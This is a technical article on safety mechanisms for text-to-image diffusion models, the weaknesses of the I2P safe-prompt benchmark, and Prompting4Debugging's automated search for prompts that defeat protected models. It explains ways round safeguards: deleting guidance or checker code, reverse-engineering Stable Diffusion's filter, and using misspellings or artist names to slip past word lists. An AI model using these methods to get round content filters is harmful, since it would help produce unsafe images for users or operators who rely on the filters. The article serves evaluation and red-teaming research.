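# Automated search for problematic prompts in text-to-image diffusion models, and the weakness of safe-prompt benchmarks

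## How diffusion models turn text into images, and how they are made safe

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that produce a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The best-known open one is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that hold what the network has learned, and run it on their own computer. Its developers trained it on more than two billion captioned images from the web. According to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023), they chose not to exclude images marked as potentially inappropriate. The model can therefore produce nudity, gore and much else that few operators want to show the public.

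Operators respond by adding a *safety mechanism*, anything meant to stop inappropriate images. A model without one is an *unconstrained model*, and a model with one is a *protected model*. To test the mechanism, researchers usually run the protected model on a *safe-prompt benchmark*, a fixed list of risky prompts on which it should produce clean images. A good result covers only the prompts on the list. *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that searches for *problematic prompts*, those that make the model under test produce an inappropriate image. The paper reports that around half of the prompts that benchmarks had counted as safe could be altered until a protected model failed. The significance of such a figure depends on how the models work, what each safety mechanism changes in them, and how researchers count a failure.

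### From noise to picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) set out in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, training takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$, each value of which comes from a bell curve:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step number $t$ sets the proportions. At step 1 the factor $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the image is almost untouched; at the last step, number 1,000 in their experiments, it is close to 0 and hardly anything but noise remains. A network called the noise predictor, $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy image and the step number and has to work out which noise went in. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down by adjusting the weights $\theta$, is the squared error of that guess, averaged over images, steps and draws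 of noise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Generation reverses this process. The program starts from pure noise, uses the predictor to estimate the noise, subtracts a little of that estimate, and repeats. It takes many small steps (Chin and colleagues used 25) because guessing a whole picture from noise in one step is extremely hard. The *random seed* is the number that fixes the starting noise. The same seed, prompt and settings produce the same image again. Another seed gives a different image for the same prompt, and that image may be unsafe even if the first was safe, so a single image can't show that a prompt is safe.

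The strongest diffusion models that work on raw pixels took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days to train. To reduce this computation, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved diffusion into a *latent space*. An encoder compresses the image into a much smaller grid of numbers, $z$. Noise is added and removed in this grid, and a decoder turns the final grid back into pixels. Stable Diffusion is a model of this type.

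Software first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up an *embedding* for each, a list of numbers representing it. A separate network, the text encoder, then turns the sequence of embeddings into the text condition $c$. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on about 400 million image-caption pairs to place matching images and captions close together in a shared space. The noise predictor takes in $c$ through *cross-attention* layers, where each region of the unfinished image draws on the tokens most relevant to it. The loss has the same form as before, with $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$ in place of $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$.

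Tokens come from a finite list, but embeddings are continuous, so a program can shift an embedding by a thousandth. The network will process the result whether or not anyone would type a prompt like it. Much of the automated search described later relies on this.

One more ingredient makes the picture follow the prompt closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without a condition, by randomly dropping the condition during training. In text-to-image models an empty caption, $\varnothing$, can serve as the missing condition, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes. At each generation step the program makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

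$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Ho and Salimans write the same formula in terms of $w$, where $s = 1 + w$. If an entry of the prediction is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, a guidance scale $s$ of 7.5, the default in Chin and colleagues' experiments, gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. The bracketed difference acts as a direction towards what the prompt describes. Two of the safety mechanisms below reverse this direction for an unwanted concept.

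### Where a safety mechanism can act

**Prompt filters** check a request before the image model runs and either refuse it or let it through. A filter may be a list of banned words or a language model that compares the request with a policy. It doesn't change what the image model can draw. Because it checks the text rather than the picture, it can pass a prompt that produces a harmful image or refuse one that would produce a harmless image.

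**Guidance during generation** adjusts the noise estimate at each step without changing the model's weights. The simplest form is the *negative prompt*, a description $S$, written by the user or operator, of what should not appear. The program replaces the empty-caption prediction in the formula above with $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S)$, so each step moves away from $S$ as well as towards the prompt.

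Safe Latent Diffusion, the method of Schramowski and colleagues, keeps the empty-caption prediction and adds a third one for the unwanted concept. Without two refinements that come below, it reads:

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) - \gamma\big], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

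The term $\gamma$ is the direction towards the unwanted concept, and the minus sign turns it into a push away. The weight $\mu$ has a separate value for each number in the latent grid. It is zero wherever the prompt's prediction exceeds the concept's prediction by at least a threshold $\lambda$, so the push acts only where the prompt seems to be leading towards the concept. The standard $S$ is a list of twenty terms, including violence, nudity and weapons. The refinements are a warm-up period, during which the push stays off so that the picture's composition can settle, and a momentum term, which strengthens a push that keeps pointing the same way.

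The method has four settings, from weak (a warm-up of 15 steps) to maximum (no warm-up). The medium setting tended to put a nude figure in a bikini, while the stronger ones added more clothing, such as a dress. A negative prompt can't be adjusted this finely and usually produces a quite different picture. Neither method retrains the model, so neither removes anything from it, and a person who runs the model on their own machine can delete the extra term from the code.

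**Concept erasure** rewrites the weights themselves. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, proposed Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which needs only a short text naming the concept $c$. They want an edited model that produces an image less often the more strongly the original model associates that image with the concept:

$$P_{\theta}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

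Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones, and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, $P(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x\mid c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients turns each probability into something that a noise predictor already estimates, and the result is a training target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\varnothing,t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

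This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed. Training uses the model being edited to generate half-finished images of the concept, then runs a frozen copy of the original model twice on each image, once with the concept's name and once without. It combines the two predictions as above and adjusts the edited model's weights so that its prediction matches the result. This needs no outside images and takes 1,000 updates. The text encoder and the decoder do not change. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits concepts that usually appear only when the prompt names them, such as an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers of the noise predictor. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

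They also state that nobody can circumvent the erasure, even with access to the weights. There is no switch to turn off, but the training target includes only one text, $c$, and does not directly address the many other inputs that might lead to the same picture. Search methods are designed to find those inputs. The question is still relevant for models newer than Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes the ESD loss as the main erasure term in many current methods, and examines whether its direction degrades in newer models that generate images in very few steps.

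Developers can also remove unwanted material from the training data, but this takes a lot of computing and has only partly worked. Stability AI filtered the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train. Gandikota and colleagues tried 4,703 risky prompts on versions 1.4 and 2.0, and counted 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

**Checks on the finished image** come last. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reverse-engineered the one that shipped with Stable Diffusion. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished image into a vector, and the checker computes the cosine similarity between that vector and 17 stored vectors, each representing an unwanted concept. If any similarity exceeds the threshold for that concept, the user gets a black image. The model has already generated the original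 image by then, so the check only controls whether the user sees it. As with guidance, anyone who has the code can remove the check.

Commercial services combine several of these layers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, the company filters its training data and has a language model check each request against policy. A second monitor checks the text and any uploaded images, then checks the finished picture before it is shown. With the larger model, 1.09% of the prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke violations ended with an unsafe image being shown. In the sexual category, the blocking layers stopped 89.1% of prompts, and only 10.4% led to a safe picture. OpenAI labeled the results automatically, and the card warns that the labels may contain errors.

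### Who decides that an image is unsafe

Most of the experiments involve thousands of images, too many for people to look at, so researchers use a *judge*, usually a classifier, to decide which images are unsafe. Two judges appear repeatedly in these experiments.

NudeNet detects nudity in images. The current package returns a list of body parts, each with a position and a confidence score, according to the *NudeNet* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software. The labels include faces and bellies, so a researcher has to choose which ones count as nudity. An older version had a separate classifier that gave a single score for "unsafe". Researchers who report using NudeNet may therefore have run different tests. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, while Chin and colleagues used the classifier and called an image unsafe if it scored above 0.45.

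Q16 covers the rest, from violence to hateful symbols. It is named after question 16 in *Datasheets for Datasets*, a questionnaire for people who publish data. The question asks whether anything in the dataset might be "offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) built Q16 in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* by steering CLIP with a set of pictures that 2,716 people had rated for moral content. The best version reached 96% accuracy on that set, with a precision of 0.95 (the share of flagged images that are true violations) and a recall of 0.97 (the share of true violations that it flags).

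Those figures somewhat overstate Q16's accuracy. The test used only the 962 pictures that raters found clearly bad and the 712 they found clearly good, leaving out the ambiguous ones, which make up over 40% of the 2,941 in the set. The pictures also date from 2018 or before, so none came from a diffusion model. Q16's designers deliberately made it over-cautious because they meant it to flag images for a person to review. Without that review, it will label some harmless images inappropriate, as Schramowski, Brack and colleagues acknowledged when they used it to score Safe Latent Diffusion.

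Tests also differ in how much access the tester has to the model. In *white-box* testing, the tester has the model's weights and can compute how a tiny change to an embedding would alter the noise prediction. A search program can use this result to choose which direction to move in. In *black-box* testing, the tester can only supply inputs and see outputs, like any outsider using a commercial service. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) identifies the need for white-box access as the main weakness of Prompting4Debugging.

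### Counting failures

The main measure in this literature is the *attack success rate*, which some papers call the failure rate. It is the share of tests that produced an inappropriate image, where a test can be either an image or a prompt. Schramowski and colleagues made ten images for each prompt and reported the share of all images that the judges flagged. Chin and colleagues made three images for each prompt and counted the prompt as failed if any of them was unsafe.

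The second rule gives higher numbers from the same model. If each image has a chance $p$ of being unsafe, independently of the others, then at least one of $k$ images is unsafe with probability $1-(1-p)^k$:

| Chance per image | Any of 3 unsafe | Any of 10 unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% |
| 20% | 48.8% | 89.3% |

Real prompts differ in how often they produce unsafe images, which weakens the effect. Suppose one prompt in ten always gives an unsafe image and the other nine never do. The rate per image is again 10%, but the rate per prompt is also 10%, however many images the tester makes. A model with a 10% rate per image can therefore have an any-of-three rate anywhere from 10% to 27.1%, and converting one rate into the other requires the results for each prompt.

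Counting by prompt is reasonable, because a user who generates three images and gets one unsafe picture has still got an unsafe picture. But the rule multiplies the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. If the 5% in the top row of the table is the share of clean images the judge wrongly flags, 14.3% of prompts would fail even on a model that never produced anything unsafe.

### Stable Diffusion's image checker, tested by hand

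Before anyone automated the search, people looked for failures by writing prompts and inspecting the results. Rando and colleagues' October 2022 study is the best-known example for Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's developers had published the safety checker's code, but they gave the 17 concepts it checks for only as vectors, explaining that they wanted to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues ran lists of likely words through CLIP and compared the resulting vectors with the published ones, much like guessing a weak password from its hash. They recovered 15 concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly.

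All 17 of the checker's stored concepts were sexual. It had none for violence or gore, and it let such images through in tests. It also missed some nudity. CLIP represents the whole image as one vector, so if a scene has many unrelated details, its vector can be far from every stored concept even when part of the image is explicit. Images generated from one hand-written prompt got past the checker about half the time.

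It also blocked images it should have allowed. A harmless prompt about Donald Trump in a swimsuit produced blocked images for 8 of 15 seeds, but the same prompt with Joe Biden or "a man" in his place produced none. Fifteen seeds is a small sample, but it shows that changing the seed alone can change whether a prompt's image is blocked.

The study confirmed the gap, which was total for violence. It could not establish how large the gap was for nudity, because the researchers tried only a handful of prompts and said their analysis was not exhaustive. A person had to think of each prompt and inspect the resulting image, and would have had to start over if the checker were revised. Chin and colleagues cite this work and give the same reason for automating the search, writing that prompts people find by hand "are hard to scale".

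## I2P, the standard list of inappropriate image prompts

A fixed list of prompts removes some of that labor, because anyone can run it on a new model and compare the results with earlier ones. The best-known list for image models is I2P, short for Inappropriate Image Prompts, which Schramowski and colleagues released in late 2022 along with Safe Latent Diffusion. It contains 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion.

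The team wanted to measure what they call inappropriate degeneration, the tendency of a model trained on unfiltered web data to produce offensive images, sometimes for prompts that don't ask for them. In one experiment they generated 100 images for each of 50 countries, using a neutral prompt that named the country. On average 35% of the images showed nudity, but for Japan over 75% did. The training data was skewed in the same way, with 90% of the 100 training images closest to the Japan prompt being explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries.

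For a wider test, they first tried RealToxicityPrompts, an existing benchmark for language models. Its sentences don't describe anything visible, and Stable Diffusion mostly produced jumbled letters from them. They therefore needed prompts that people had written to generate images.

### Collecting the prompts

I2P covers seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Schramowski and colleagues described these with 26 keywords and phrases and searched for each one on Lexica, a website for searching images made with Stable Diffusion. Lexica stores the prompt, random seed and settings used to make each image. The team collected the prompts for the top 250 results of each search, up to 6,500 in all, and had 4,703 left after removing duplicates. The average prompt is 20 tokens long.

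Lexica uses CLIP to compare the search phrase with the images, and ignores the words of the prompts. A search for "suffering" therefore returns pictures that look like suffering, whatever their creators typed, so some prompts on the list read as harmless. The method also let in prompts that don't belong, because the 250th result may have little to do with the search phrase. The team inspected results by hand, but according to the datasheet that accompanies I2P, the prompts "are not guaranteed to generate inappropriate content".

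The categories differ in size. The appendix lists 25 search phrases, one for hate and four for each of the other categories. Hate can therefore have at most 250 prompts, while each of the others can have up to 1,000. An average over the whole list gives hate little weight.

The method also ties the list to one model. A prompt could enter I2P only if Stable Diffusion had turned it into a picture close to one of the search phrases. A model with different weaknesses could score well on I2P without being any safer.

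### What the labels record

I2P labels each prompt with every category whose search returned it. The team also generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and recorded the percentage that the classifiers flagged as inappropriate, with separate figures for Q16, NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's own image checker. The dataset also includes the seed, guidance scale and image size.

A prompt is labeled "hard" if at least half of its ten images were inappropriate. The datasheet describes a hard prompt as one from which inappropriate content is difficult to remove. But the ten images came from the unconstrained model, so the label reflects how often that model produces inappropriate images and doesn't directly measure how well a safety mechanism works. It's also a rough estimate. A prompt with a true rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of producing five or more inappropriate images and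 being labeled hard.

None of these labels measures severity, so a splatter of blood counts as much as a mutilated body. *InGuard* (2026) likewise criticizes safety benchmarks in general because their annotations record which risks a prompt carries and how often it produces them, but not how serious each risk is.

Every prompt has a toxicity score from Perspective API, an online service for rating text. Only 1.5% of the prompts, about 70, counted as toxic. Schramowski and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a prompt's toxicity and the share of inappropriate images it produced, and concluded that suppressing bad words is not a reliable defense.

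### The original test

Schramowski and colleagues ran the whole list through Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without a safety mechanism, making ten images per prompt, or about 47,000 for each version. They counted an image as inappropriate if Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. The table gives the percentage of inappropriate images, and SLD stands for Safe Latent Diffusion.

| Category | No mechanism | Negative prompt | SLD medium | SLD strong | SLD maximum |
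|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40 | 18 | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Harassment | 34 | 16 | 17 | 13 | 9 |
| Violence | 43 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 16 | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Sexual content | 35 | 12 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Shocking images | 52 | 28 | 30 | 20 | 13 |
| Illegal activity | 34 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Overall | 39 | 18 | 19 | 13 | 9 |

The strongest setting cut the overall rate by more than three quarters. Only the strong and maximum settings of Safe Latent Diffusion worked better than a negative prompt, although the paper states that the method does so without limiting the claim to those settings. The medium setting did slightly worse than the negative prompt, and the weak setting, at 29%, did much worse.

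The test also favored Safe Latent Diffusion in a way that the paper doesn't discuss. Of the 20 terms that the mechanism steers away from, 14 are also among the search phrases used to find the I2P prompts. A list built from other search phrases might have given a less favorable result.

Schramowski and colleagues warn that the judge's false positive rate, the share of harmless images that it wrongly flags, is roughly equal to the rates for the maximum setting. They believe, based on an assumption rather than a count, that most of the remaining 9% are mistakes by the judge. (They write "false negatives" here, evidently a slip.)

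Suppose they are right, and the judge flags 9% of clean images and misses no bad ones. If the true rate is $t$, the measured rate is

$$m = t + 0.09\,(1-t)$$

Solving for $t$ gives a true rate of about 33% for the unconstrained model, 10% with the negative prompt, 4% with the strong setting and zero with the maximum. But the measured rate would also be 9% if 5% of the images were truly inappropriate and the judge wrongly flagged about 4% of the rest. Someone would have to look at the images to find out which explanation is right.

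The judge's error rate can't be the same for every model, either. In *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) ran I2P on 11 models with the same two classifiers, over 1.5 million images in all. The unconstrained models scored between 31% and 55%. MultiFusion, which combines Stable Diffusion 1.4's image generator with a different text encoder, scored 31%, and guidance similar to Safe Latent Diffusion brought that down to 4%. A judge that always flagged 9% of clean images could not produce a score of 4%. Its false positives must depend on what the pictures look like, so a safety mechanism might lower its score partly by making pictures brighter or blander. Brack and colleagues acknowledge that neither classifier was designed for AI-generated images and that it is unclear whether image quality and style affect the measurement.

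### Finding the worst prompts

An average of 9% could mean that every prompt fails occasionally or that a few fail nearly always. To tell these apart, Schramowski and colleagues reported a second figure, the *expected maximum inappropriateness*. Let $r_j$ be the share of inappropriate images among the ten for prompt $j$. Draw 25 prompts at random, note the highest share among them, repeat this many times and take the average:

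$$\text{EMI}_{25} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le 25} r_j\right]$$

A person who tries 25 prompts from I2P and generates ten images for each should expect 96% of the images in the worst batch to be inappropriate if the model is unconstrained. The maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduces this only to 60%, although it reduces the average share of inappropriate images from 39% to 9%.

If every image had the same independent 9% chance of being flagged, the worst of 25 batches would have about three flagged images in ten. The reported figure is twice that, so the flagged images must cluster on particular prompts. Brack, Friedrich and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 11 models and attributed it to outlier prompts that keep producing inappropriate content even when guidance is on.

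Some of these outliers reflect the judge's mistakes rather than the model's, and the maximum picks up more of those mistakes as more prompts are drawn. With 200 prompts, the expected maximum for shocking images came close to 100% even at the strongest setting, while for sexual content it stayed at about 50%. Schramowski and colleagues attributed much of this to Q16's false positives and questioned whether the measure suits large numbers of prompts, so their main results stop at 25 prompts. The measure is still useful for finding prompts whose images a person should check.

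### How many of the prompts are really tests

Less than a year after I2P's release, three members of its team, Brack, Schramowski and Kersting, examined the list in *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023). They wanted prompts for the Adversarial Nibbler challenge, a public contest to collect harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe images. They compared I2P with a list of 800 words banned by Midjourney, a commercial image service, and found that filtering on those words would have blocked 34% of the prompts. The share was almost four times as high for sexual content as for hate, because the banned words are mainly sexual.

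I2P is clearly much less innocent than the 1.5% toxicity figure suggests. Perspective rates how offensive a text is, and a polite request for a gory or erotic painting isn't offensive in that sense. The 34% figure probably overstates the number of openly risky requests, though, because some banned words have innocent uses.

From the prompts that passed the filter, the team kept those for which at least half of the images were inappropriate. About 1,100 remained. That leaves some 2,000 prompts, over 40% of the list, that neither contain a banned word nor usually produce an inappropriate image, even with no safety mechanism in place. A protected model gets credit for every clean image it makes from these, though the unconstrained model would have made mostly clean ones anyway. (Chin and colleagues' notion of an ideal prompt, which a later section explains, deals with this by requiring that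 the unconstrained model fail.)

The 1,100 prompts also show how easily word lists fail. Misspellings and words closely related to banned ones got through. Ordinary compliments about a person's looks, combined with words that aren't erotic, reliably produced images of nude women. The names of certain artists had a similar effect, because the model had learned what those artists usually paint or photograph.

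Brack and colleagues acknowledged that many of their 1,100 cases are arguable. A significant portion of the prompts produce disturbing pictures, often in the style of painters known for such work. These count as inappropriate under I2P but probably wouldn't under Adversarial Nibbler's narrower definition of safety. An adult artist and the parent of a small child would also disagree about them, and no single classifier threshold can satisfy both.

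Another difficulty is that whether an image is inappropriate can depend on context. Over 100 of the prompts, about a tenth, concern public figures, including 80 about Donald Trump. Most of the resulting images show the person in a situation that could damage their reputation, such as being in jail. Brack and colleagues describe such images as generally safe in isolation but possibly inappropriate in a larger context. Yet these prompts were selected only because Q16 or NudeNet flagged at least half of their images. Neither classifier has information about who the person is or how the image will be used, so they were either responding to something other than the harm to the person's reputation or wrong.

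### Complaints from later users

Some researchers found that they had to correct I2P before using it. In *PromptGuard*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) present a safety mechanism that adds a learned embedding to every prompt. Their appendix complains of "several incorrectly labeled or inappropriate categories" in I2P, and they had GPT-4o sort the prompts again. They also left out all of I2P's sexual prompts "due to its relatively low quality" and used a different list for that category.

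The complaint is believable because the category labels come from image searches, not from anyone reading the prompts. But Yuan and colleagues don't say how many labels were wrong or what they mean by low quality. Part of the mismatch comes from their own scheme, which has a political category that I2P never had. They also describe the prompts as "manually tailored", but a script collected them from Lexica.

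In the blog post *What's in the data?*, Bavalatti (2025) also discarded the original labels and asked ChatGPT to classify the prompts under a broader scheme of harms. Sexual content dominated, while terrorism, fraud, political misinformation and eating disorders hardly appeared. A large share of prompts fitted no category with reasonable confidence. The shortage of eating disorder prompts is odd because "eating disorder" was one of the original search phrases and could have brought in up to 250 prompts. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT classified the prompts by their text, whereas Lexica had matched the search phrases to images. A prompt can produce an emaciated figure without mentioning food or illness. Relabeling prompts by their wording, as both Bavalatti and Yuan and colleagues did, can therefore remove the cases that made I2P interesting, in which harmless wording produces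 a harmful image.

The choice of judge affects the results at least as much as the choice of labels. Yuan and colleagues scored their results with two automatic judges, a classifier that sorts images into several unsafe types and LlavaGuard, a vision-language model. On the prompts they had relabeled as political, the classifier flagged 36% of the unconstrained model's images as unsafe and 37% with Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting, so the mechanism appeared to have no effect. LlavaGuard flagged 22% without the mechanism and 8% with it, a reduction of nearly two thirds.

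### From measuring models to proving that a defense works

According to its datasheet, I2P should "only be used to measure inappropriate degeneration" in image generators. It can do this reasonably well if readers don't mistake 39% for the rate that ordinary users experience. The searches were designed to find prompts whose images looked inappropriate, so the figure is mainly useful for comparing models.

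Showing that a safety mechanism works is a more demanding task, and Schramowski and colleagues used I2P for it in the paper that introduced the list. A claim that a mechanism is safe covers prompts that aren't on the list, including those from people trying to defeat it. I2P includes no prompts from such people. Its prompts came from Stable Diffusion's Discord server, which, as Brack, Schramowski and Kersting point out, had no input filter, so its users had no reason to disguise what they wanted. Good results on I2P are therefore evidence about people who ask plainly or get a bad image by accident, and much weaker evidence about anyone else.

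Some recent studies use I2P for something close to its original purpose. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) uses 220 of the prompts to study how often newer kinds of image generator produce unsafe pictures, and *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) includes I2P in its evaluation of those models. But researchers presenting a new safety mechanism still commonly cite a low I2P score as evidence that it works.

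In the abstract of *Beyond the Safety Tax*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) report "7% unsafe on I2P" for SafePatch, a separate network that corrects the noise prediction at each step. This is lower than the 9% that Schramowski and colleagues reported for Safe Latent Diffusion, but the two tests had different baselines. Unconstrained Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 27% in Meng and colleagues' tests and 39% in the original test, which used the same pair of classifiers. Differences in NudeNet's version or threshold could account for some of the gap. Relative to these baselines, SafePatch removed 74% of the flagged images, slightly less than the 77% that Safe Latent Diffusion removed in 2022. Meng and colleagues also write that the competing mechanisms "remain around 20%", although their table lists two of them at 11% and 12%.

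I2P has also been used for training. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, used 3,390 of its prompts to train a model that rewrites risky requests based on the images they produce. They call these prompts toxic, but the prompts make up 72% of I2P, and Perspective rated only 1.5% of the full list toxic. They then tested the model on 50 I2P prompts in each of six categories, using Q16 and NudeNet to judge the results. Q16 had also supplied part of the training signal, so the model was tested partly on a measure it had been trained to satisfy. Jeon and colleagues recognized this and added another classifier as a check.

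In October 2026, *Haste Makes Waste?* still called I2P "widely-used" and ranked safety mechanisms on it, while reporting that newer models score low on it even without a mechanism. It attributes the low scores to I2P's prompts being less explicit than those in the paper's main benchmark. Scoring the images with NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's image checker probably also contributes, because these tools would overlook most of what the six non-sexual categories contain.

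*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026), published the same month, found no such drop. Han and Lee used NudeNet together with OpenAI's moderation service, which covers more kinds of harm, and measured 44% for the unconstrained Stable Diffusion 3.0. They divided I2P into 1,400 prompts for training their mechanism and 647 for testing it, and treated every prompt as a request for an unsafe image. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion scored 23%, far above the 9% in the original 2022 test. The two tests used different model versions, judges and prompt selections, so no one can say how much each contributed to the difference. Han and Lee's own mechanism scored 21%, the same as SAFREE, an older competitor.

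They ran both the original prompts and altered versions that they had made with Prompting4Debugging and three other search methods. Their tables list the unaltered I2P prompts under the heading "Naive".

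## Prompting4Debugging: finding prompts by matching two models

Prompting4Debugging appeared in September 2023, and Chin and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. They knew of no earlier automated tool for finding prompts on which a diffusion model with a safety mechanism fails. Their program first uses a model without a safety mechanism to generate an unwanted picture, then adds noise to it. The program then searches for a prompt that makes the protected model predict the same noise as the unprotected one.

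### The objective

The search for a single prompt has three steps:

1. The unconstrained model generates a picture $x$ from a starting prompt $P$.
2. The encoder compresses $x$ into the latent grid $z$, and the program mixes in random noise, as in training, to get the noisy grid $z_t$.
3. Both models predict the noise in $z_t$. The unconstrained model receives the starting prompt and the protected model receives a candidate prompt $P^*$, which the program keeps adjusting to bring the two predictions together.

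In the notation of the earlier formulas, the loss that Chin and colleagues use is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c^*, t) \rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise predictor of the unconstrained model and $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ is that of the protected model. Their weights, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, stay fixed, and only the candidate prompt changes. The text encoder turns the starting prompt $P$ into the text condition $c$ and the candidate prompt $P^*$ into $c^*$. The step number is $t$. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two predictions.

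For Erased Stable Diffusion, $\theta'$ stands for the edited weights. For Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts, $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ means the prediction after guidance. The program can also omit this guidance during the search and restore it for the final test, which Chin and colleagues found helpful. When the guidance is omitted for Safe Latent Diffusion, the two networks in the loss are identical, so the starting prompt would give a loss of zero. The search can then only look for other wordings that produce the same picture, and the loss does not favor wordings that get past the safety mechanism.

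Each update needs one noise prediction from each model, whereas generating a picture takes 25 steps. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, estimate that one standard search method would need at least 512 images per search step if it scored candidates by their finished pictures. Prompting4Debugging still takes 20 to 30 minutes per prompt on two GPUs, so a thousand prompts would take two to three weeks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, attribute much of the computation to the second model and propose a search that doesn't use it.

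### Why equal noise should give similar pictures

The argument is easiest to follow with the generation method that Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, which adds no fresh randomness along the way. Write $\hat\epsilon$ for the predicted noise. Each step then computes

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon$$

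The fraction is an estimate of the finished latent grid, and the last term adds back a smaller amount of noise. The values of $\bar\alpha$ come from a fixed schedule, so the next grid depends only on the current grid and the predicted noise. The starting noise therefore determines the picture for a given model and prompt, as *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) notes. Two models with the same schedule and decoder produce the same picture if they start from the same noise and predict the same noise at every step, even if their weights and prompts differ.

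In practice the predictions only come close to matching, and the effect of a mismatch depends on the step. In the fraction above, an error in the predicted noise is multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$ when estimating the finished grid. That factor is about 0.33 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9, and about 10 when it is 0.01. The same error therefore changes the estimate about 30 times as much at the noisier step, but the loss counts it equally at both steps.

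The prompt's influence also varies between steps. Williams and colleagues cite earlier work which found that prompts strongly affect the picture only in a narrow range of steps. When $z_t$ contains little noise, the prediction hardly depends on the text because the picture is already visible. A small loss at such a step is weak evidence that the candidate is good, because almost any prompt would achieve it. Zhang and colleagues write the loss as an average over many steps and draws of noise, which a program can approximate by drawing new steps and noise at every update. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* treats the loss as a special case of one summed over all steps, which a later section derives.

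Chin and colleagues choose the final prompt by comparing pictures as well as using the loss. The program makes 3,000 updates to the prompt. After every 50, it has the protected model generate a picture from the current candidate and measures the cosine similarity between that picture and the original one. It keeps the prompt with the highest similarity among up to 60 pictures, so it passes over a prompt with a low loss if another prompt produces a closer match.

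### Searching without an image classifier

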